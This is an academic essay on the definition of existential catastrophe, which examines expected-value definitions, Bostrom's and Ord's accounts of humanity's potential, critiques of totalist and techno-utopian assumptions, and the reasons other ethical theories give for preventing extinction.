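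If the plateau and expansion were equally likely beforehand, and the plateau is worth a fraction r of what expansion is worth, the share lost is (1 − r) / (1 + r). With α at 0.8, the loss exceeds α only if r is less than one ninth. The limit is one third if α is 0.5 and one nineteenth if α is 0.9. Ord seems to favour a demanding standard, with an α of about 0.9, since he suggests in a note that at most about a tenth of the future's value could remain after an existential catastrophe. He also says that it isn't clear how to evaluate increases in the scale of civilisation, and that there is "much disagreement" about it. This disagreement accounts for the difference between the first two rows.

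It also matters that the war is an event. Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that Bostrom's definition compares us with the most optimistic future we could reach, so merely failing to achieve something extremely good counts as a catastrophe. They think it more natural to talk about events, and they call an event that greatly raises expected value an existential eucatastrophe. Greaves gives the example of founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet, which is naturally an event, whereas never founding one is not. On this approach, a totalist could regard settling space as a eucatastrophe without having to say that never settling it would be a catastrophe. An event that made settlement far less likely, like the satellite war, could still be a catastrophe.

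The definition therefore doesn't entail totalism. People with very different values can apply it without contradiction, and their conclusions differ roughly as one would expect.

### If extinction is not a loss

In every row of the table, extinction is at 0 and both other futures are above it. The formula needs something like this because it measures every other disaster against extinction.

Suppose someone expects the good and the bad in humanity's future to cancel out exactly. On this view, the expected value of the future is the same with or without extinction, so the threshold, α times the gap between the two, is zero for any α. Any event that lowers expected value, however slightly, then counts as an existential catastrophe. The destruction of one minor painting would qualify, but extinction would not, because it would not lower expected value.

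The formula gives strange results even before the gap reaches zero. If extinction would be a loss of only 1 and a severe but ordinary war would be a loss of 10, the war would be far over the threshold.

The definition works less well for people who think extinction would be an improvement. If the expected value of the future is −100 and the value after extinction is 0, the gap is −100, and with α at 0.8 the threshold is −80. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −80, so it qualifies. A reform that permanently removes 70 units of misery also qualifies, because it counts as a loss of −70. Painless extinction counts as a loss of −100, so it doesn't qualify.

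Some philosophers hold views of this kind. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, discusses David Benatar, who thinks human lives are not worth starting because of the suffering they contain, and Todd May, who takes seriously the idea that our extinction would be desirable because of what we do to animals. He also reports that Derek Parfit, in the last book published in his lifetime, asked whether the good in all of history will outweigh the bad. Parfit leaned towards yes, but wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

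Person-affecting views cause a different problem. On the simplest version, painless extinction is a loss only to people now alive, who would miss the rest of their lives. Imagine that a pandemic painlessly kills 85 per cent of humanity, and that the survivors are no worse off and rebuild everything within two centuries. If everyone had the same number of good years left, the pandemic destroys 85 per cent of what extinction would have destroyed. If α is 0.8, the pandemic counts as an existential catastrophe, even though humanity fully recovers. Greaves's extra requirement that the loss be permanent would exclude the pandemic, but on this view it would also exclude extinction, because two centuries after either event nobody would be missing anything they would otherwise have had.

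If neutrality makes worlds incommensurable, the gap may have no size. Steele considers the change from extinction to world peace. People now alive gain enormously and everyone added has an excellent life, but under neutrality the two outcomes are plausibly incommensurable. She finds this arguably the most disturbing thing about neutrality. Someone who accepts neutrality has no definite number to put in the brackets on the right-hand side of the formula.

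Greaves assumes "for simplicity" that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and says that her definitions pick out very bad events only if this is true. People who disagree would need a definition with a different benchmark. She leaves open what that should be, because it probably depends on why they think extinction is less bad.

She does sketch one possibility: if the reason is harm to animals, the benchmark could be the value of human lives alone. If, to use invented figures again, future human lives are worth 100 and the harm humans do to animals is worth −150, the future as a whole is worth −50. The original threshold is then −40, which is useless, but a benchmark of 100 gives a threshold of 80. A permanent tyranny that treats animals no better and makes human lives worth 90 less is now a catastrophe, and painless extinction is not, as May's argument would lead us to expect.

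The repair works, but if people who disagree about extinction each need their own benchmark, they no longer share a definition in which only V varies. They may still agree that the tyranny belongs on the list, but extinction, the field's standard example, will be on only some people's lists.

A definition based on potential handles one kind of pessimism better than one based on expected value. Mogensen writes that pessimists might agree with Ord about our potential "but prophesy it will be dashed". If potential is the value of the best future still open, extinction destroys it even for someone who expects the actual future to be dreadful, as long as she thinks a very good one is possible. But that reading fails for the dictatorship with a small chance of escape. It also doesn't help with Benatar's view, on which even a comparatively good human future would consist of lives not worth starting.

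### Is this assumption just totalism?

Totalism implies that extinction would be enormously bad only if the future would otherwise contain much more happiness than suffering, which is partly a question of fact. Greaves notes that some people consider early extinction a net benefit "even by total utilitarian lights", once they count what humans do to other species.

Whether survival looks good also depends on attitudes to risk. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, starts from a totalist theory on which only human pleasure and pain count. In his model, a long happy future is worth 10¹⁹ units and has a probability of one in 100,000, while a long miserable future is worth −10¹⁹ and has a probability of one in ten million. The happy future therefore adds 10¹⁴ to expected value and the miserable one subtracts only 10¹², which makes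 survival look very good. But Pettigrew argues that even a utilitarian need not maximise expected value, and may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. If a rule increases the weight of the miserable future relative to the happy one by much more than a hundredfold, the total becomes negative and extinction looks better than survival. He expects many readers to take this as a reason to reject the totalist theory or the consequentialism he combines with it, but doesn't take a side.

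This affects Greaves's definition directly, because she invites readers who reject expected value to substitute their preferred measure of uncertain prospects. A sufficiently cautious totalist who does so will get a negative threshold, just like May.

In *A good exit*, Handfield thinks that the main reasons for prolonging our species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations, and that any impartial reasons will probably eventually favour ending it. If he is right, an impartial version of the benchmark might work today but fail for our distant descendants.

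Michael Da Silva argues that extinction is not necessarily bad on most plausible consequentialist theories, because large enough gains to the present generation could outweigh the loss of future welfare. This is compatible with the benchmark, which requires only that extinction without such gains would be a great loss.

The assumption doesn't require totalism either. The second row of the table describes someone who thinks a vast civilisation is barely better than a modest one, and by her values extinction would still lose 95 out of a possible 100. Mogensen says that many people agree extinction would be a tragedy but agree less on why. Some appeal to the number of flourishing lives that could still come, and others to the importance of conserving valuable things that already exist, including humanity. Someone in the second group, who thinks about humanity roughly as one might think about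 an old forest, has reasons to accept the benchmark that don't involve adding up welfare.

The expected-value definition is neutral between totalism and many of its rivals, but it assumes that it would be enormously bad for humanity to end early. Benatar and May would need to change the benchmark before they could use the definition, and so would a totalist who agreed with May about animals.

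## What kind of future do the founding texts describe?

The one-sentence definitions give little detail about the future, so critics who find totalist values in them rely on longer works by the same people. The most important are Bostrom's papers of 2002, 2003 and 2013, and Ord's *The Precipice*. These works describe what Bostrom and Ord think humanity stands to lose, and Bostrom quantifies it.

### "Astronomical Waste"

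Bostrom (2003) points out in *Astronomical Waste* that stars are burning with nobody to use their light. He thinks an advanced civilisation could use it to support enormous numbers of people with good lives. Each year that humanity delays colonising space is therefore a loss, because people who could have lived never will.

To estimate the cost, he takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. By one estimate, technology that engineers have already outlined could get 10⁴² computing operations per second out of each star. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore run

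10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

human minds at once, so a century's delay costs about 10³⁸ lives. Bostrom also gives a more cautious estimate that assumes ordinary biological people. If an average star can support 10¹⁰ of them, each second of delay still costs more than ten trillion lives.

These figures seem to call for haste, but Bostrom argues for caution. Let p be the probability that humanity ever colonises space, T the time for which the galaxies remain usable, d the delay before colonisation, and v the value produced each year afterwards. The expected value is then

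p × v × (T − d)

This formula reproduces Bostrom's reasoning, though he doesn't write it himself. T is billions of years, whereas nothing we do is likely to change d by more than decades. Even if T is only one billion years, raising p by one percentage point is worth at least as much as avoiding a delay of ten million years. A utilitarian should therefore care far more about whether colonisation happens than when. Bostrom concludes that for utilitarians "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" can be simplified to "Minimize existential risk!"

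He openly says that his main argument rests on the utilitarian assumption that we want to maximise total well-being, and he asks which parts of that assumption one could give up. A good life doesn't have to consist of pleasure or satisfied desires, and could include noble character, meaningful relationships or the appreciation of beauty. Value does have to be aggregative, meaning that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other people are also happy, and future welfare can't be discounted for being in the future. He thinks even these conditions can be loosened somewhat, so long as some significant part of what is good adds up in this way. Someone who thinks that making an already flourishing civilisation larger adds little value would still have no reason to accept the conclusion.

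Person-affecting views give a different result. If none of the six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote would live to see the stars colonised, sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of them. Bostrom puts this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, which makes it "very important but not completely dominating". He gets a larger figure only by supposing that new technology might let some of these people live for perhaps billions of subjective years. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1 per cent. But people would have to survive until the technology arrives, so someone with a person-affecting view also has a reason to speed up its development.

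In Bostrom's paper, transhumanism and total utilitarianism are closer to being alternatives, although Cremer and Kemp describe them as parts of a mutually reinforcing set of beliefs. A totalist can reach Bostrom's conclusion with ordinary human lives, provided there are enough of them, while someone with a person-affecting view needs radical life extension to come close to it. Bostrom says only that mixed ethical views, which include non-utilitarian elements, might or might not lead to one of these conclusions.

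The paper argues on utilitarian grounds for giving existential risk priority, which is compatible with a neutral definition of existential risk. Bostrom quotes his 2002 definition unchanged. That definition doesn't mention space, but when he applies it, he treats the danger as "the risk of failure to colonize at all" and safety as the probability that colonisation will eventually happen. He is addressing utilitarians at this point, and for a totalist, colonisation may be a fair account of what humanity's potential mostly consists of. If he assumed the same goal when classifying catastrophes for everyone, that would be stronger evidence of built-in values.

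### Four classes of catastrophe

He comes closer to doing that in his 2013 paper, which sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. Each refers to technological maturity.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Technological maturity | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out prematurely | Not yet reached | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off | Never reached | Crunch |
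| Flawed realisation | Civilisation develops fully, but in an irredeemably flawed way | Reached | Shriek |
| Subsequent ruination | Civilisation develops fully and is then ruined before it fulfils its potential | Reached, then wasted | Whimper |

The 2002 classes used posthumanity as their standard. Beard and Torres quote Bostrom's description of a crunch, in which human life continues but humankind permanently loses its potential "to develop into posthumanity". Becoming posthuman would change what people are. A civilisation of unenhanced humans could, at least in principle, be technologically mature, because technological maturity is a change only in what people can do. The later classes are therefore less transhumanist, though just as technologically ambitious.

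Cremer and Kemp conclude from the 2013 list that an existential catastrophe is, at its core, a failure to reach technological maturity and keep it stable for as long as physics allows. They add that Bostrom counts anything short of "the full exploitation of available matter" as failure. The flawed-realisation class doesn't fit this well. A civilisation in that class has reached maturity and its future still counts as a catastrophe, so something else must make it flawed. In 2002, Bostrom described a shriek as a posthuman future confined to a very narrow band of what is "possible and desirable", and he could leave readers to decide what is desirable.

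The stagnation class is less flexible. If civilisation levels off for good before reaching maturity, that counts as a catastrophe even if the people living then lack nothing worth having. Bostrom's classes leave open what a civilisation should do with the most advanced technology possible, but they assume it needs that technology. So Cremer and Kemp are right that the 2013 classification contains a contested value, but that value isn't totalism. Someone who cared only about knowledge or beauty could also think that advanced technology was necessary.

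Schuster and Woods go further in *Endgame Philosophy*, arguing that definitions like Bostrom's make posthuman futures seem "not merely possible but rather obligatory". They cite an essay Bostrom drafted in 2007 that lists four possible futures: extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and posthumanity. In their summary, humanity is on a plateau if people cannot live much longer than now, eliminate most suffering, and raise their cognitive abilities at least two standard deviations above the current human maximum. They find it astonishing that merely remaining human could count as an existential failure. They quote a remark attributed to Picasso on seeing the Lascaux cave paintings, "We have invented nothing", and argue that art and ethics also enlarge experience.

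Bostrom's wording is more careful than "obligatory" suggests. Beard and Torres quote him as saying that the core value of transhumanism is "having the opportunity" to explore posthuman ways of living. In the 2013 paper, he says that permanently closing off any possibility of such a change "may itself constitute" an existential catastrophe. People can decide against the change without closing off the possibility. But someone who believes that human nature should stay as it is will not see losing the option as a loss.

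Schuster and Woods also object to what Bostrom's classification leaves out, and here they have better evidence of hidden values. In 2002, he called past wars, epidemics and similar disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" because they had not significantly changed "the total amount of human suffering or happiness" or decided the long-term fate of the species. *Endgame Philosophy* also describes a graph in his 2013 paper that shows world population rising through the twentieth century. According to its caption, two world wars and the Holocaust scarcely register.

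Schuster and Woods reply that genocide permanently removes some ways of being human, so it fits Bostrom's own wording about permanently curtailing potential. If each people's way of life is irreplaceable, a genocide takes something from humanity's potential that later population growth cannot restore. A population graph can't show this loss, because people are interchangeable in a headcount. Bostrom could answer that most of humanity's potential survives even so, but that requires judging how much each kind of loss matters, and his definition gives no way to do so. His choice of evidence and his appeal to the total amount of happiness and suffering suggest that he made this judgement roughly as a totalist would.

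### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp think these papers express an outlook found across most of the field, the techno-utopian approach. They state its three pillars as three claims:

- A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous amounts of utilitarian value, particularly because posthuman lives would be more fulfilling.
- Failing to realise this value, or being unable to, would be an existential catastrophe.
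- People have an overwhelming moral obligation to avoid such a catastrophe, including through exceptional actions.

They find the approach in almost every widely read work on existential risk, including *The Precipice*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. As evidence of Bostrom's influence, they counted 1,046 Google Scholar citations of his 2002 and 2013 papers in May 2021, compared with 24 for one of the few papers to propose a different way of thinking about existential risk.

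Cremer and Kemp present the techno-utopian approach as an ideal type, a description of the essential features of something that varies in practice. They compare it to capitalism. Capitalist countries differ a great deal, but it still makes sense to talk about capitalism in general and to call particular countries capitalist.

An ideal type can show what writers have in common, but not that any one of them accepts every part of it, just as you can't infer how Sweden pays for hospitals from the fact that it is capitalist. The works on Cremer and Kemp's list disagree on points that matter here. Bostrom includes technological maturity in all four of his classes, while Ord does not mention it in his definition and says that people disagree about the value of a larger civilisation. Even if the approach defines potential in utilitarian terms and Ord's book belongs to the approach, it does not follow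 that Ord defines potential that way. Cremer and Kemp partly guard against this mistake in a note saying that their criticisms apply only to those elements of the approach that a given publication uses.

In a 2024 book chapter that revises their earlier paper, Cremer and Kemp compare Bostrom's 2013 definition with Ord's and with the expected-value definition of Cotton-Barratt and Ord. They regard the last two as value-agnostic in theory, but say that all three are fixated on future value because they identify the tragedy with what will never exist rather than with the suffering and death of people alive at the time.

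### Ord's picture of the future

Cremer and Kemp argue that techno-utopian values return in practice. Their main evidence is Ord's *The Precipice*, whose last chapter, they say, gives "transhumanist space expansion" ample attention and adoration. Space is important to the book. Ord considers the future's duration, scale and quality, and reaching other worlds would greatly increase the first two. His admiration is clear from the introduction's first paragraph, where he imagines "trillions of years, to explore billions of worlds".

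But Ord begins that paragraph on Earth, writing that our planet will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which is time for millions of generations and "enough to end disease, poverty and injustice forever". He turns to space only after that, and introduces it with an "if". The passage describes how long people might live and how far they might travel, so "space expansion" is a fair description of what he hopes for here. "Transhumanist" isn't, because the passage doesn't mention altering human biology.

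Cremer and Kemp also say that techno-utopian futures are full of pleasurable, often virtual experiences and give no central role to purpose, virtue, love or justice. That is a fair description of some of Bostrom's writing. His "Letter from Utopia", which Beard and Torres quote, is a message from an imaginary posthuman who has read all our libraries in the blink of an eye and feels "surpassing bliss and delight". But the description doesn't fit Ord's opening paragraph, in which an end to injustice is one of the main attractions. Even Bostrom's 2003 paper mentions noble character and meaningful relationships, but only to point out that the argument works for people who value them.

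Ord says in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure* that a vision of a "wonderful and vast future" inspires him to think more carefully about risk. A defender can reply to Cremer and Kemp that this vision only illustrates humanity's potential and doesn't define it. Similarly, a doctor who encourages a patient by describing the mountains she could climb after an operation isn't defining health as the ability to climb mountains.

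This is a good reply as long as the illustration isn't used to decide cases. But when Ord treats the share of galaxies lost each year as the share of potential lost, he measures potential by how much of the universe we could reach. That supports Cremer and Kemp's claim about how the field uses the word.

Their case is stronger on unrecoverable collapse. They say that Ord's category includes a permanent return to non-agricultural ways of living, and that he doesn't explain why agriculture would make humanity more likely to fulfil its potential. The same goes for cities, writing and states, which people often group together as "civilisation" although historically they rarely arrived together. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality may not find a long future without industry abhorrent.

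Some reasons to fear permanent collapse do not depend on utilitarianism. People without advanced technology could not deflect an asteroid or get antibiotics for a sick child. But Ord's definition requires that the greater part of humanity's potential is gone. Anyone who thinks that a free and equal community of foragers can live about as well as people ever could will need a further argument to accept that collapse meets this definition. Classifying collapse with extinction requires assuming that much of the future's value depends on technology. Many people believe this, including many who aren't utilitarians, but the word "potential" doesn't imply it.

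### Hidden values and vague thresholds

Cremer and Kemp worry that abstract definitions make such assumptions harder to see. If a researcher says that slowing down technology threatens humanity's potential, a reader can't tell whether the claim depends on transhumanism, a forecast of economic growth or something else. A transhumanist may see slower progress as a risk, while someone else sees rapid progress as the risk. Both can use Ord's definition, and their reports may not show where they disagree.

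Cremer and Kemp's main example is Ord's treatment of artificial intelligence. They report that he considers it the largest source of existential risk over the next hundred years and acknowledges that slowing or halting its development could help. Yet *The Precipice* recommends research into making advanced AI safe, but not a moratorium, citizen surveys or democratic control. They suspect this reflects either a belief that the technology is inevitable or a desire for what it can do. The recommendation alone can't show which explanation is right, if either is, because someone who would welcome a moratorium but thought governments would never agree to one might also recommend safety research. The example therefore supports their complaint about transparency more than their claim to have found techno-utopian values.

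They also think the definitions are too vague for rigorous risk assessment. Cremer and Kemp say the field has not settled how severe the destruction of potential must be, how likely it must be that the loss is permanent, or how probable an event must be before it counts as an existential risk. Nor has it settled how to weigh the risk an action creates against its benefits, or whether speculation and thought experiments should count as evidence. As a result, whether an assessment seems reasonable depends on whether the reader shares the assessor's assumptions, rather than on a method that another researcher could repeat.

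Greaves's formula partly answers this objection, since users must choose the fraction of expected value that has to be lost. Using expected value also allows for uncertainty about whether the loss will last, though assessors still have to supply the probabilities. A definition arguably shouldn't settle how probable an event must be before governments act, just as a definition of "house fire" doesn't settle when to buy an extinguisher. But even with a precise fraction, assessors with different values can disagree, as they would about the satellite war. Vagueness makes it easier for researchers to apply their own values without noticing, but it doesn't favour totalism over other views.

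Cremer and Kemp would rather divide the subject into four fields. "Extinction ethics" would ask how bad human extinction would be, and "existential ethics" would ask which forms of society are good or bad, now and in the distant future. The other two would study the causes and probability of global catastrophes and of human extinction, and could proceed scientifically while philosophers kept debating the first two. The results would also be easier to understand. Cremer and Kemp note that journalists keep reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

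The division wouldn't make risk assessment free of values, and Cremer and Kemp don't claim that it would. Researchers often define a global catastrophe by the number of deaths, for example 10 per cent of the world's population. That is easier to measure than lost potential, but somebody still has to decide to count deaths and to set the threshold at 10 per cent. Cremer and Kemp also think it may be easier to agree on dystopias that most people would reject than on humanity's potential. They object to Ord's plan to decide later what that potential is, arguing that nobody can tell which events threaten it until that is decided.

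### How the field changed

Émile P. Torres, co-author of the history of the field, makes a similar criticism, but once used much the same language as Bostrom. *Endgame Philosophy* quotes a definition in which Torres described an existential risk as an event that permanently stops us "exploiting a large portion of our cosmic endowment of negentropy" (the universe's usable energy) to create astronomical amounts of "those things that we find valuable". The definition leaves open what is valuable, but assumes that people want as much of it as the universe can provide. A totalist would want that, but a monk who values a life of prayer may see no reason to create as many such lives as possible.

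In their history, Beard and Torres criticise the field's early work for this kind of ambition. If its purpose is to subjugate nature, maximise economic productivity, explore posthuman life and create some 10⁴⁶ people, they write, most people will probably find it absurd, because they don't share those goals. They add that this doesn't necessarily make the field's claims false. Torres has also argued that colonising space could have catastrophic consequences, including suffering on an astronomical scale, though others in the field expect it to make extinction far less likely. Torres's objection should trouble totalists too, because in their view enough suffering would make an enormous future worse than none.

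Beard and Torres divide the field's history up to 2020 into three waves. They don't regard these as separate schools, since many researchers have moved between them and the later waves have not replaced the earlier ones. The first wave is the transhumanist and utilitarian work that began with Bostrom.

The second wave came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do as much good as possible. The movement had no prior commitment to transhumanism. Most of its members were utilitarians or sympathetic to utilitarianism, but they meant their case for protecting the future to apply to whatever people value, including art, science, sport and romance. Beard and Torres say that Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2015 definition, which belongs to this wave, "differs markedly" from Bostrom's because it doesn't depend on technological maturity, but Cremer and Kemp call the two very similar.

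Each pair is right about a different part of the definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord removed the technological benchmark, so a reader no longer has to agree that levelling off is a disaster, but they still measured a catastrophe by lost future value. Second-wave writers often added the assumption that a bigger future would contain more value, whatever one values, which isn't part of the 2015 definition. Bostrom said his 2003 argument needed this same aggregative assumption. It is broader than totalism, because it can apply to works of art or scientific discoveries as well as welfare, but it still favours larger futures.

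The concept's transhumanist origin doesn't settle what it means now. Mathematicians developed probability theory partly to analyse gambling, but people who disapprove of gambling still use the theory. Later writers kept much more of the transhumanists' interest in a large future than of their commitment to posthuman life.

Researchers in the third wave come from a wider range of disciplines and pay less attention to what an ideal future would be like. Beard and Torres discuss the lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann, who rejects the focus on lost future value. She thinks an existential catastrophe would be bad because of the harm to "living, breathing human beings" as it happened. On this view, extinction is no longer far worse than a catastrophe that humanity survives, and slow problems such as soil erosion and freshwater scarcity deserve much more attention. The philosopher Adrian Currie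 also does without potential, describing an existential risk as "a threat to some thing's existence", usually that of the human species or some crucial part of civilisation.

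## What reasons do other ethical theories give for protecting humanity's future?

A familiar argument for worrying about extinction is that the future might contain 10³⁰ people, so even a tiny chance of losing it matters enormously. In a 2020 podcast interview about *The Precipice*, Ord said this argument had always struck him as "a bit like a trick", similar to a proof that zero equals one in which nobody can find the mistake. He wanted to show that many principles lead to the same concern, and that a reader needs to accept only one of them.

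A reader who accepts one of these arguments has a reason to prevent some catastrophes, but perhaps not everything on Ord's list, and perhaps not ahead of feeding people now. The permanent but decent plateau that followed the satellite war tests how far other theories agree with totalism. A totalist who thought expansion likely would call the plateau an enormous loss. If other theories give no reason to mind it, they agree with totalism on fewer points than it seems.

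### Ord's arguments

The value of the future still moves Ord most. He says he wouldn't be that concerned about existential risk if every trend pointed to a dreary future with hardly any value. He also gives reasons that rely less on what the future will contain.

The most obvious reasons concern the people alive when an extinction catastrophe happens. In almost any realistic scenario, they would die early and see the end of everything they cared about. That is a reason to prevent extinction on nearly any ethical view, though it applies almost equally to a war that leaves a few survivors, and not at all to a plateau in humanity's development in which nobody dies early. Its strength depends on how likely the disaster is. In *Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2022) rejects longtermism but thinks a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction should be a major focus of global attention. With eight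 billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths. He would take even a one-in-a-billion chance seriously, but that is only eight expected deaths, and someone who counts only people now alive could probably prevent more through ordinary safety measures such as installing smoke alarms.

Another argument is based on our debt to past generations. According to Ord, we owe our long lives and prosperity to some 10,000 generations that passed on what they knew and improved on it, in what Edmund Burke called a partnership of the generations. Without them, we couldn't make even a crude iron shovel. We can't repay the dead, but we can look after our inheritance and hand it on, and if we let humanity die out, we would be the first generation to fail. People on the plateau would not have failed in this way, because they could hand on medicine, law and literature in good order even if they had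 little to add. The duty doesn't obviously grow with the number of people who come after us, because we owe it at least partly to those who came before.

Ord also criticises humanity's character. He compares humanity to an adolescent who is strong enough to get into serious trouble but thinks only about the next eight hours, and he wants it to become more patient and prudent. On this view, recklessness is a fault even if we are lucky enough to avoid disaster. But a civilisation could settle for a plateau after long and careful thought, without being reckless. The comparison also has a problem apart from Maheshwari's doubt that humanity is an agent at all. The adolescent is imprudent because she risks a future that would be good for *her*, but if nobody would be worse off for missing humanity's future, it is hard to say whose interests humanity neglects. A totalist can answer that the future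 would be good whoever lives in it, but this argument was meant for people who don't want to rely on totalism.

Finally, Ord mentions an idea he associates with Carl Sagan, Martin Rees and Max Tegmark. Earth may be the only place in the universe with life, or at least with intelligence, so our extinction might remove something that exists nowhere else. This reason to care about extinction doesn't depend on how many people would otherwise have lived, but it would be much weaker if intelligent life turned out to be common. On the plateau, intelligence still exists for as long as the Earth stays habitable.

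In a more ambitious version, humanity is significant because it could explore the whole cosmos and fill it with value. Jim Holt, who reviewed *The Precipice* for The New York Review of Books in 2021, thinks this prospect is what really moves Ord. In this version, staying on one planet would be a failure. But the argument then depends again on the value of the future, and on the belief that reaching more of the universe creates more value.

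### The people who come after us

If extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, the reason seems to be that no one outlives the people who die. As Mogensen points out, billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early, but in that case others will outlive them.

Samuel Scheffler explained why humanity's future matters in his 2012 Tanner Lectures, later published as *Death and the Afterlife*. Holt describes two of his cases. In one, we learn that a nearby supernova will destroy the world in a hundred years. In the other, everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early in the second case, yet Scheffler thinks we would find it profoundly depressing, because so much of what we do has a point only if there are people after us. Someone looking for a cure for cancer or trying to build more just institutions is working on something that others will have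 to finish or use. Friendship, games and physical pleasure would keep more of their value.

The argument gives people who care nothing for abstract sums a strong reason to prevent extinction in the near future, but much less reason to prevent extinction a billion years from now. Holt illustrates this with the boy in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. We find this funny because nobody's reason for doing homework depends on what happens that far ahead. Holt concludes that we should do enough to give our present values a hope of being realised, and that later generations are responsible for safeguarding the species after that.

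This works for dangers that later generations can still deal with. But suppose we could save ourselves some trouble by releasing a pollutant that will certainly make everyone infertile in 10,000 years, whatever later generations do. Our own projects would be safe, so Scheffler's argument, as Holt develops it, would give us little reason not to release it. The people alive then would have an excellent reason to wish we hadn't, but we can take account of that reason only if we care about them for their own sake.

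A plateau would leave most of our projects intact. A physicist who sees her work as part of an endless inquiry might feel it had lost some of its point, but teachers, judges and cancer researchers would still have successors.

If Handfield is right that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species, our descendants may face a tragic conflict between those reasons and their own attachments and projects.

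### Humanity as something to conserve

Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) develops the idea that we should conserve humanity because it has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo summarises Frick's view by comparing humanity to wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures. On this view, valuing such a thing properly includes being disposed to keep it in existence.

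Valuing something in this way is different from wanting more of it. Someone who values tigers wants the species to survive, but she needn't think that a world with a million tigers is ten times better than a world with a hundred thousand. Similarly, someone can think human extinction would be terrible without thinking there should be as many people as possible. Unlike Scheffler's argument, this one doesn't weaken if extinction is further in the future.

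Whether it counts against a plateau depends on what has to survive. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, notes that Frick raises this question at the end of his paper without giving a positive answer. She doubts that many people, if pressed, would define humanity as simply all living humans. They seem to treat it almost as a corporate body that exists independently of its members, and often include some of their reasons for valuing it in the definition. Someone who defines humanity partly by its endless search for knowledge could say that the people on the plateau have survived but humanity has not. On an ordinary understanding, though, humanity survives there with its languages, families and arts.

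It is also hard to say how much final value weighs against present needs. Most of us would regret losing a great cathedral more than losing an office block, but we wouldn't let a crowd drown to save it. Humanity is presumably worth far more than a cathedral, but that doesn't settle how many malaria deaths to accept for a slightly better chance of preserving it. Someone who appeals to final value can't answer that question by multiplying by future population, as a totalist would.

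### Complaints from individuals

Contractualists believe an act is wrong if it violates principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only on behalf of individuals, not on the grounds that it makes the universe contain less value.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies contractualism to four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, because a merely possible person has no complaint about never existing, and the loss of civilisation doesn't in itself give any particular person a complaint. The despair that Scheffler describes counts because it harms the people who feel it. But if everyone freely and happily decided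 to have no children, a contractualist would struggle to explain why the resulting extinction was wrong.

One can dispute the point about possible people. Perhaps someone who would have had a good life can have a claim to be brought into existence, and contractualism doesn't obviously rule this out. Even then, many contractualists would compare claims one by one instead of adding them together, so a trillion possible people would not automatically outweigh one living person with a stronger claim.

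Strict person-affecting views lead to a similar conclusion, since nobody is worse off for never existing. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, classifies positions on extinction as equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and deaths involved in how it comes about. Further-loss views, such as totalism and Frick's appeal to humanity's final value, also count what extinction prevents as a loss.

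Person-affecting theories struggle to explain why a permanent dictatorship would be bad for later generations. The takeover changes who meets whom and which children they have, so after a few generations the people living under the regime would not have existed without it. They may be miserable, but if their lives are worth living, they are not worse off than they would otherwise have been. Some theorists avoid this problem by comparing these people with those who would have lived without the dictatorship, as if they were the same people. They can then condemn the dictatorship while still denying that extinction harms future people.

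On suffering-focused views, preventing suffering has priority over creating happiness. Someone who holds an extreme version may welcome a painless extinction because it would prevent all later suffering. She may also prefer the plateau to expansion, and so might welcome the satellite war, because a civilisation confined to one planet has fewer opportunities to create suffering on a vast scale.

### A Thomist argument

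Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, asks what a follower of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas should think about existential risks. He considers only cases where humanity causes its own extinction before any other intelligence replaces it, which excludes asteroid strikes and permanent stagnation.

Riedener begins with natural law. Aquinas thought that we can learn God's plan for us from our natural inclinations: to preserve ourselves, to have and educate children, and to seek the truth, above all about God. Individuals may choose not to have children, as monks and nuns do, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If we drove ourselves extinct, we would together fail in that duty irreversibly, and in every other part of our purpose too, since nobody can flourish if nobody exists. Riedener therefore calls driving ourselves extinct a total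 moral failure of the species.

Riedener's next argument appeals to humility. For Aquinas, the gravest sin is pride, by which people claim powers that belong to God, including power over life and death. A species that died because it could not control its own weapons would have overestimated its mastery of them and decided the fate of perhaps millions of billions of possible people. Riedener also appeals to human dignity. Aquinas thought that humans bear God's image because they alone among bodily creatures can know God.

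Riedener thinks many Christians can accept these ideas without following Aquinas on contraception or suicide. He acknowledges that Christians have not always agreed: St Paul seems to suggest that celibacy would be best for everyone, and the Cathars, a medieval sect, considered procreation evil. He also rejects the reply that God would never let humanity die out. He concludes that Christians should regard preventing self-inflicted extinction as extremely important.

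But this doesn't make the plateau a catastrophe. People there can raise children, live justly and seek God, and they may be less prone to pride than people who colonise galaxies. In Survival, Riedener's example of a good future, ten billion people at a time live very good lives for another billion years. His evidence that this is possible is about how many people the Earth can support and for how long. The Benedictine monk could accept Riedener's whole argument and still see no loss of potential in never leaving the planet.

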